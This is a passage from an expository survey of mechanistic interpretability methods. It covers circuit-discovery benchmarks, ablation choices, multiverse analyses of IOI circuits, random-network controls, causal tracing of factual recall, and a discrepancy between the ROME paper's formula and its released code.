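Another way to judge a method is to test it on models whose circuits are already known. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) released 86 such small transformers in *INTERPBENCH*, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. They trained each model so that swapping activations in a chosen part has the same effect as changing the matching step of a known algorithm. They also penalised the model whenever a swap elsewhere changed the output. The resulting weights are much more like those of ordinary models than Tracr's weights, which are mostly zero.

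On the 16 main models, ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, a method that learns which units to keep. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown which was better. Gupta and colleagues also found no significant difference between ACDC and a faster method, edge attribution patching (EAP) with integrated gradients. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, for all edges at once. The integrated version averages gradients over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

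Even when the circuits are known, the results depend on the ablation method. When Gupta and colleagues used mean ablation, only units inside the circuits affected the output, but with zero ablation some outside units did too. They suggest that the known circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation is unreliable. A more specific explanation is that the training method allows outside units to contribute a constant, which zero ablation removes. The models are also very small and each runs a single algorithm, so a method that succeeds on them may fail on a large language model.

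### A fixed benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes the prompts, the paired counterfactual prompts and the score. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers upload circuits, and the benchmark scores them on private test data. For IOI, the private data contain names and objects that do not appear in the public sets.

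The benchmark defines faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the logit difference, *C* the circuit, *N* the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Subtracting *m*(∅) changes the meaning of the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5, and ablating everything with a counterfactual that reverses the answer gives −3.5. A circuit with no preference between the two names then scores 50% instead of 0%.

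Mueller and colleagues do not want the result to depend on one circuit size, so they measure *f* at sizes from 0.1% of the model's edges up to all of them. If *C<sub>k</sub>* is the circuit that contains a share *k* of the edges, the two final scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that perform the task strongly, while CMD (circuit-model distance) is lower for circuits that match the full model. Leaving out the negative name movers would improve an IOI circuit's CPR but could worsen its CMD, so CMD is the better measure for explaining what the model does.

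EAP with integrated gradients did best overall. For IOI in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits, and its CPR was 1.85. These two scores must come from different circuits, because if *f* averages 1.85, its average distance from 1 is at least 0.85. The method presumably ranks edges by signed effect for one score and by absolute effect for the other. Researchers who report both scores should therefore specify which circuits each one describes.

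*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the benchmark in which three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data and chose among the rest by optimisation. Its method had a CMD of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small, but 0.45 for multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where the best existing method had 0.09. Another team's method, which scores whole paths, had a CMD on IOI of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. Either method would have looked much better in a paper that tested it only on GPT-2.

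A fixed benchmark also lets researchers compare a new method with earlier ones without rerunning them. Arora and colleagues ran only RelP, an alternative to integrated gradients, on Llama 3.1 and took the other methods' scores from the benchmark paper. Such a comparison would mean little if the data or the scoring differed.

### What the benchmark leaves open

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that "the metric defines the task", as does the choice of counterfactual. Their benchmark tests every circuit with counterfactual activations, which favours methods that also use them to search for circuits. For IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched with counterfactual activations, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. They expected this because searching with counterfactual activations most resembles the test. The result therefore does not refute Li and Janson's case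 for optimal ablation.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses the benchmark but criticizes CMD because a method that correctly identifies components with strong negative effects will include them early, which lowers *f* and worsens its CMD. This criticism is fair when the goal is to find important components, but less convincing when the circuit is meant to behave like the full model, since a small circuit dominated by negative components does not behave that way.

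Averaging over sizes can also hide a reversal. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares IOI circuits in a standard model and an adversarially trained one. The table gives the number of edges at which each model's circuit first reached a given faithfulness:

| Faithfulness | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
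| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model has the larger area under the faithfulness curve, 0.87 to 0.60, but the adversarially trained model needs a smaller circuit to reach 90% faithfulness.

None of these scores tests what the individual heads do, but a stricter test, causal scrubbing, does. If a researcher claims that a head only detects whether a number is even, the test replaces the head's activation with one from a different even number and checks that the output stays the same. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation and acknowledges that this is less strict than full causal scrubbing.

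### CircuitKIT

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library released in July 2026. It offers 13 search methods and six checks, including two kinds of faithfulness, stability across data samples and comparison with random circuits. It builds on TransformerLens 2, and its licence allows research use but not commercial use.

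Four of its methods gave these results for IOI in GPT-2 small. The last column shows how many of 15 heads from the published circuit were among a method's top 15 components.

| Search method | Faithfulness, corrupted activations | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP, a variant with adaptive steps | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
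| CD-T, which splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

CD-T has the lowest score in the first column and the highest in the second. Seth and colleagues credit Miller and colleagues with showing that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. Miller and colleagues' 2024 paper did not test this directly, but these results show a reversal, at least for one random seed. CD-T found none of the published heads, but this does not make its circuit wrong, because 12 of its top 15 components were MLPs, which Wang and colleagues had not studied.

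Across six model families and two tasks, circuits found by EAP with integrated gradients had faithfulness scores between 0.91 and 1.00 with corrupted activations, but between 0.24 and 1.00 with zero ablation. The high scores are less impressive because the circuits are large. In Llama-3.2-1B, the IOI circuit kept 371 of 528 components. In Gemma 2 2B, the IOI circuit scored 1.00 with corrupted activations, but its logit difference was only 1.2 times that of a random selection of the same size. Beating random circuits is also easy. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets of edges of the same size.

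The two scores differed most for a circuit that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B refuse harmful requests. When activations outside the circuit were replaced with corrupted ones, the circuit recovered 85% of the gap between harmful and harmless requests. When those activations were set to zero instead, the score was −2.61 and the model leaned towards complying. The first result supports the claim that the circuit carries the information that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but not that its components can produce a refusal on their own.

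## How often defensible settings change the conclusion

Two ablations led to opposite conclusions about the Qwen refusal circuit, and the ablation is only one of many settings a researcher must choose. Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 2010s, when they realised that trying several reasonable analyses and reporting only the best could make almost any result look significant. One of their remedies was the multiverse analysis, in which the researcher lists the reasonable options for each setting, runs every combination and reports all the results. For example, three ablations, two scores and four sets of prompts give 24 combinations, or specifications.

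A specification curve, a common way to show the results, puts the estimates in order and marks the choices behind each one (*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, 2026). Such results can be read for the spread of the estimates or, as most scholars of the method prefer, for which choices lead to which results (*IPMAN*, 2026). Both readings depend on which specifications the multiverse includes. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) argues that it should include only those that someone is prepared to defend, and traces the instability of one well-known multiverse to specifications that fail this test.

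### 15,840 ways to find the IOI circuit

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied the method to circuits. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and tool would file the same statement. Mahale tested this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using AutoCircuit. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome.

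The grid varied seven settings, with every option taken from published code:

- the objective that the search uses to rank edges (seven options)
- the ablation (seven)
- the corrupted prompts, for the five ablations that use them (four)
- the metric that evaluates the circuit (four)
- the threshold that determines its size (three)
- the wording of the prompts (two)
- the random seed, which selects the prompts (five)

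This makes 18,480 specifications. One of the seven objectives crashed every time because AutoCircuit's code could not compute a mean squared error against whole-number targets. Mahale did not fix the code, since the library was part of what the study was testing. Of the remaining 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold and 8,279 did not.

A program written by Mahale then turned each circuit into a short claim. In the main version, the claim states whether the circuit lies mostly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, which gives nine possible claims.

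### Flip rate and overlap

As *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) points out, multiverse analyses usually track a number, such as a regression coefficient. Mahale's claims are categories, so the study measures their spread by the flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen specifications give different claims. If *n<sub>c</sub>* of the *N* specifications give claim *c*, the flip rate is

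$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose that three out of five specifications give "early layers" as the conclusion and two give "late layers". Of the ten possible pairs, three agree on "early" and one agrees on "late". The other six differ, so the flip rate is 60%.

The Jaccard overlap compares the circuits themselves. It is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

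$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If each circuit has four edges and they share two, there are six different edges in total and the overlap is 2/6, or 33%.

### What changed the claim

The flip rate was 73.2%. The maximum, which would occur if all nine claims were equally common, is 88.9%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications. Mahale proposes that a claim is fit to file only if at least 80% of specifications agree on it, or 95% under a stricter standard. No version of the claims met either threshold, including the simplest, which has only two categories.

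Fixing any one setting helped only a little:

| Setting held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Wording of prompts | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

The median overlap between circuits was also low, at 4%, mostly because their sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of 0.1% with it. Going by the sizes that Mahale lists, the median would have been only 5% even if every larger circuit had contained every smaller one.

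Circuit size also affects the claims. Mahale says the two most common claims, "early layers, distributed" and "late layers, sparse", contradict each other. But the first must come largely from the biggest circuits and the second from the smallest. Both can be true if the ten most important edges are in late layers while most of the top ten thousand are in early ones. Naming one dominant group of layers is also a crude summary, since the circuit Wang and colleagues published has heads in early, middle and late layers.

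The fairest comparison is therefore between circuits of the same size, with size left out of the claim. This gives a flip rate of 27.1%. That average covers the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which all gave the same claim, probably because they include so much of the model. At each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs differed in the main version of the claims.

Mahale also drew random sets of edges from the same model. With size held fixed, claims based on these sets flipped in 42.3% of pairs, compared with 27.5% for the discovered circuits, so the search does better than random selection. The random sets were more stable from 500 to 2,000 edges, but only because random sets that large touch nearly every component and so nearly always lead to the same claim.

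### How far to trust the flip rate

The threshold rule left an uneven sample of specifications. It discarded 68% of those that used the logit difference, the usual measure for IOI, but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour weakens without the circuit. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the remaining specifications instead of the planned 25%.

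Some combinations may also not be defensible. Each option appears in published code, but researchers may never have used a particular ablation with a particular metric. Some options, such as zero and mean ablation, measure different things. Two analysts who make different claims for this reason don't really disagree, but a regulator who read only the claims would not know that.

Adding reasonable methods that AutoCircuit lacks, such as optimal ablation, would lower the flip rate if the extra specifications mostly agreed with each other, so their absence doesn't support Mahale's claim that the rate is a lower bound. The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale has published a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M, but had not run that experiment when the paper appeared in August 2026.

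### Can different circuits be one mechanism?

The strongest objection to Mahale's conclusion is that two circuits may look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this on a copying task, in which the model has to predict D after a prompt of the form "A B C D … A B C". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a fifth, mixed condition. They extracted a circuit for each of three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 circuits in total.

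In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands overlapped by 37% on average. Two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 39%, and each worked about as well on the other's data as on its own. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

The researchers then took the edges that all five conditions shared and added those that appeared in only one band's circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others, so edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In another test, they replaced the residual stream at the final position with one from a prompt in a different band. The four larger models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same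 band.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised table after another. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, and circuits for different rules by 21%. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

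Mahale's reply is to compare circuits prompt by prompt. On average, two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Two circuits that each get 70% of prompts right would agree on 58% by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). If they actually agree on 60%, kappa is 0.02/0.42, or about 0.05. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015 and concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable.

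The low kappa could have other causes. At the low end, average accuracy was only 51%. If a circuit counts as correct when it ranks the right name above the other one, 51% is no better than guessing, and circuits with random outputs will agree only by chance. The seed also changes which prompts the experiment uses, and Mahale does not say whether all circuits were scored on the same prompts. If they were not, kappa would be near zero for most pairs, whatever the circuits computed.

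Prompt-by-prompt agreement also gives little support to the case for a single copying mechanism. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts. Given the circuits' accuracy, unrelated errors would produce about 79–92% agreement. The case for a single mechanism rests on the transfer and replacement tests.

Both studies can be right, because they varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method with fixed settings, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale changed the method, the metric and the size, and included circuits that hardly perform the task. Quite possibly, good circuits found in one way share a mechanism while circuits found in many ways do not. To test this, someone could score only Mahale's more accurate circuits on the same prompts and run the transfer tests on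 them.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare models by their activations instead of their circuit edges. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, then check whether one model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If they don't, the two models are treated as using the same algorithm. On IOI, the average score was at least 0.73 within each of the GPT-2 and Pythia families but only 0.13 between them, which matches earlier circuit studies. Sun and Toneva still use a published circuit to decide which components are safe to change, so an error in that circuit could affect the result.

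### More than one explanation can fit

Even with unlimited data and agreed settings, there may be no single right answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces every output. The two circuits are the same size, so a preference for smaller circuits can't decide between them.

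More interventions help in this case. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0. Only the circuit with both neurons predicts the result of every such intervention. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when more than one value fits the data equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR (1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), they found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly. On average, each circuit had 536 labellings of its neurons as logic gates, such as AND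 and OR, that fitted the activations.

The median number of explanations of this kind rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but none of the networks in the size experiment had exactly one. The same algorithm placed in different neurons counts as a different explanation, so these totals overstate the number of distinct algorithms.

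Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that reliably lets them do so. But a perfect score on the usual tests does not establish the stronger claim that a circuit is *the* way a model performs a task.

### Variation from the choice of prompts

Circuits can also change because the sample of prompts is too small. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this with the bootstrap, drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and running the whole search on each. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, subject-verb agreement and the greater-than task.

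On average, two circuits from resampled data overlapped by 56%. An edge's effect varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Its standard deviation was often about half its mean when the researchers measured the effect exactly in GPT-2 small, and often larger than the mean when they estimated it with EAP, a fast gradient method. Changing a few prompts can therefore move an edge above or below the cut-off.

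Changing the method could have a larger effect. For IOI in the chat version of Llama, two settings produced circuits of six and nine edges that shared one edge, an overlap of 7%. But all seven settings produced IOI circuits of 3 to 12 edges that disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. As in Mahale's study, some of the instability may come from circuits too small to do the task.

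More prompts or better estimates might make the circuits converge, so the bootstrap result does not prove that several explanations are equally valid. In the two-neuron example, however, choosing between A and B would require a new kind of intervention, no matter how much data was collected. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 80% across at least 100 resamples.

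### Random-network controls

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because they ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Several methods, including probes, SAEs and circuit searches, give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

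The remedy is to run the same analysis on random networks:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score.
2. Make *B* networks with the same architecture and random weights, and apply the method to each.
3. Count how many of them, *k*, score at least as high as the trained network.

The *p*-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}$$

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, it is 1/21, or just under 5%.

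Comparing a trained network with randomly weighted ones can change a conclusion considerably. Probes on every layer of a trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 BERTs with random weights. When probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the tokens and remains after a pass through random weights.

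A control with random weights tests different things depending on which weights are random. In an experiment on Pythia-160M, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers, to isolate what those layers add. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. This fell to about 38% by the last random layer, while the trained layers did better.

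Passing the control makes it unlikely that the architecture and input alone produced the score. It does not show that the model uses the information, since a probe can extract information that no later layer uses. It also does not show which competing explanation is correct, because a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B would both beat most random networks.

For circuits, the control is also harder to apply. A GPT-2 with random weights is about as likely to predict "John" as "Mary", so calculating the usual IOI faithfulness score would mean dividing by a number close to zero. Researchers more often compare a circuit with random sets of edges in the trained model, as Mahale did. That comparison shows whether the search picks edges better than chance, but not whether it would return a circuit in a model that cannot do the task.

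## Factual recall: corrupted prompts, localisation and a discrepancy in the ROME code

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" must have learned the fact in training, since the answer is not in the prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, stores such facts. They released their code, a set of 21,919 test facts, and a method for rewriting a fact in the model's weights. Other researchers used these to re-test the paper's conclusions, and two years later some of them found that the code did not implement the paper's formula.

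### Causal tracing on one fact

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for the Space Needle prompt. The prompt has nine tokens, and the first four ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le") make up the subject. The paper's main model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

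1. Run the prompt and save the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens. The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Repeat the noised run, but restore one activation to its saved value, for instance the residual stream after layer 15 at "le".
4. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" has risen above 0.1%, then do the same for every other layer and position.

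A full trace of this prompt takes 252 restorations. Meng and colleagues also repeated each trace with ten different draws of noise.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring late layers at the end of the prompt recovered much of the loss, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. The new finding was an earlier site at the subject's last token, where restoring the residual stream at layer 15 raised the average probability by 8.7 percentage points.

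To separate the effects of MLPs and attention, Meng and colleagues restored only the output of one or the other. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. They then restored the residual stream at that token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring higher layers still worked, but restoring the lowest layers did little, so the lowest layers' effect had depended on the MLPs above them.

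"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject at its last token and output stored information about it. Attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. The subject's last token is not always the decisive one. In a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows".

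Meng and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and with several kinds of noise, but the noise has to be strong enough. They used three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, and with a third of that, the effects became too small to tell apart. For GPT-J, they give the amount of noise as 0.025, while Hase and colleagues report 0.094 and say they are following Meng and colleagues.

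### A subject swap instead of noise

Zhang and Nanda used the same model and behaviour but corrupted the prompts differently. They built 145 pairs of equal-length prompts from the public ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They swapped one subject for the other instead of adding noise, then restored MLPs at the subject's last token, five layers at a time.

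Recovery had a clear peak around layer 16 after noise, but the peak was hardly visible after a swap, whether recovery was measured by probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak after noise was two to five times as high as the peak after a swap.

The choice of score mattered more for token positions than for layers. The table shows the total effect at the subject's last token divided by the total effect at its middle tokens:

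| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Subject swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |

Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts with noise and used probability as the score. Replacing the noise with a swap makes the last token stand out even more. If the noise is kept but the score is logit difference, the last token has less effect than the middle tokens combined. The last token's importance therefore doesn't come only from the noise, but its size depends heavily on the score.

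Restoring several layers at once also makes the peak sharper. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a window blocks corrupted information from entering between the restored layers, or that several layers together do something that none can do alone. In either case, a result for a ten-layer window does not show that any one of those layers is responsible.

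They attribute the difference between noise and swaps to noise giving the model inputs unlike anything it saw in training. Their evidence came from IOI, where noise disrupted the name movers. They do not claim that the noise results are wrong. Noise does not always give the sharper peak, since swaps gave one up to four times sharper on addition and subtraction in GPT-J.

Another possible reason is that the two corruptions remove different information. Noise hides everything about the subject, including that it is a landmark. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are both landmarks, so swapping one for the other removes only what distinguishes them. If the MLPs around layer 16 mainly work out what kind of thing the subject is, noise would reveal their role but a swap would not.

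### Is the traced layer the best one to edit?

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing the weights. An MLP expands its input into a longer vector, which they call a key, then multiplies the key by a matrix *W* to produce its output, the value. If a middle MLP stores facts, changing *W* so that the key for "Space Needle" produces a suitable new value should make the model place the Space Needle in, say, Paris.

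Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), makes such a change in about two seconds. After edits to GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original on almost every edited prompt and on 96% of rephrased ones. On prompts about similar subjects, it still gave the right answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. A model edited to locate the Eiffel Tower in Rome also generated text placing it across from St Peter's Basilica.

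Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm the tracing results, but they had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues made the comparison fact by fact. They chose 652 public test facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited it separately at nine layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits to that fact should work best in the layers where its tracing effect is strong.

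The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

The case is weaker than these two percentages suggest. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

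The tracing could still be right. Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where a model carries information, while editing shows where a change best alters the answer. All layers add to the same residual stream, so a large enough change in one can override what the others contribute. The results also fit the conjecture that any middle layer could store a fact. But a successful edit to a layer is then poor evidence that the model originally stored the fact there.

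### Where later studies find facts

Studies from 2026 still disagree about which layers matter for factual recall. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that the MLPs most engaged when the model generates facts are in layers 12–18 of Llama-3.1-8B and layers 20–26 of Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B the strongest block is also layers 12–18, but the signal is more spread out. Its method slides a window over neighbouring layers, so it always returns an unbroken block. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) also uses patching but reaches the different conclusion stated in its title.

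*MicroLens* (2026) studies Gemma-3-4B on prompts like the earlier one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It uses two tools that translate the residual stream at each layer into words. At the city token, the state is among the first tool's top five words from about layer 7, but among the second's only from layer 22. The state later appears at the last token, a few layers before the capital does. This order matches the 2022 account, in which the model first processes the subject and then moves the information to the last token.

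Both tools can read the information in the state at the last token, but replacing that state does not change the answer, so the model does not seem to use the information there.

### One key in the paper, two in the code

A subject's key depends on the words before the subject, so ROME averages the key over several random openings. The number of openings is 50 in the paper's main text and 20 in its appendix. Let *k̄* be this average and *k* the key from the plain prompt. The aim is to find a new matrix *Ŵ* that turns *k̄* into the new value *v* while changing the layer's other outputs as little as possible.

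Let the columns of *K* be keys from ordinary text, and let *C* = *KK*ᵀ, which the researchers estimated from 100,000 keys on Wikipedia. Solving this constrained least-squares problem gives

$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda\,\bar k^\top$$

where Λ is a vector still to be found. Multiplying by *C*⁻¹ and requiring *Ŵk̄* = *v* gives the update in the paper:

$$\Delta_{\text{paper}} = \frac{(v - W\bar k)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top\,\bar k}$$

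The released code instead computed the following, with the plain key in the two boxed places:

$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v - W\,\boxed{k}\,)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top\,\boxed{k}}$$

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) identified the mismatch in *Rebuilding ROME*. (A different team built INTERPBENCH.) They knew that a single ROME edit sometimes ruins a model, so they looked for a reason in the method's mathematics, found none, and then checked the code.

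The mismatch is visible in the copy used by EasyEdit, a library of editing methods. The file *compute u* averages the key over the openings, while *compute v* reads it from the plain prompt and finishes with this line:

```python
right_vector = (target - cur_output) / torch.dot(cur_input, left_vector)
```

Here `cur_input` is *k*, and `left_vector` is *C*⁻¹*k̄* rescaled to length 1. Each file looks reasonable on its own, so the error is easy to miss.

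### Why the update can explode

The divisor in the paper's formula is a kind of squared length, so it is always positive, but the code divides by a product of two different vectors, which can be close to zero if they point in unrelated directions. As an invented example, suppose that *C* is the identity matrix, *k̄* = (1, 0), and the edit has to move the layer's output by a distance of 1. The last two columns show how far the edit also moves the output for an unrelated subject with key (0.5, 0.5).

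| Plain key *k* | Divisor, paper | Divisor, code | Unrelated output moves, paper | Unrelated output moves, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| (0.02, 1) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 25 |

When *Δ*<sub>code</sub> multiplies *k*, the divisor cancels and the layer outputs exactly *v*, however large the update is. A test of the new fact can therefore succeed even if the same edit wrecks the model's other outputs.

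Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same mismatch and measured the divisor. In GPT-J, its average size was 12.78 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that broke the model. One edit could raise GPT-J's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 49 to 25,909. When the averaged key was used throughout, the worst of these edits raised it only to 52.

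They also explained why most edits were harmless. In nearly all the cases that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was the first token of the prompt. Activations at the first position are unusual, so the plain key there is very different from the averaged key, which uses random openings that move the subject to a later position. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral avoided this problem because their tokenizers add a BOS token. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, these models broke too. TransformerLens adds a BOS token by default, so someone who ported the faulty code to it might never have seen a collapse.

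The choice of test data could also hide the error. According to an earlier abstract of *Rebuilding ROME*, models collapsed on the 2022 paper's own facts but not on zsRE, another common test set. The zsRE prompts are questions such as "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", so the subject usually comes later in the sentence, which probably explains the difference.

### What the fix changed

Gupta and colleagues tested three versions of the code on 5,000 facts. They scored each version by combining how often the model prefers the new answer on the edited prompt, how often it does so on rephrased prompts, and how often it keeps the right answer for similar subjects.

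| Key used in the formula | Each edit on a fresh GPT-J | All 5,000 edits in sequence on one GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, as in the original code | 89.3 | 57.5 |
| Averaged key throughout, as in the paper | 92.2 | 80.2 |
| Plain key throughout | 91.4 | 75.6 |

For single edits on GPT-2 XL, the fix made almost no difference (89.35 before and 89.18 after). The error has little effect on single-edit results because few facts break the model when edited. Yang and colleagues' percentages suggest that about 85 of the 21,919 test facts broke GPT-J. If so, 5,000 edits would include about 20 such facts. These would spoil only their own results if each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, but when edits are made in sequence, the first one can ruin the model for every later edit.

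The fix also has a drawback. For the facts whose edits used to break GPT-J, edits with the averaged key left the model intact but produced the new answer only 31% of the time. Those test prompts begin with the subject, so the model uses the plain key, which the edit no longer targets. Adding a random opening to the test prompt raised the success rate to 100%.

### How the error spread and came to light

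The main results of the 2022 paper still hold, since they concern single edits, and Meng and colleagues had said that ROME was not meant for large-scale use. The error did more damage to later work on repeated editing, in which researchers treated sudden collapse as a weakness of the method.

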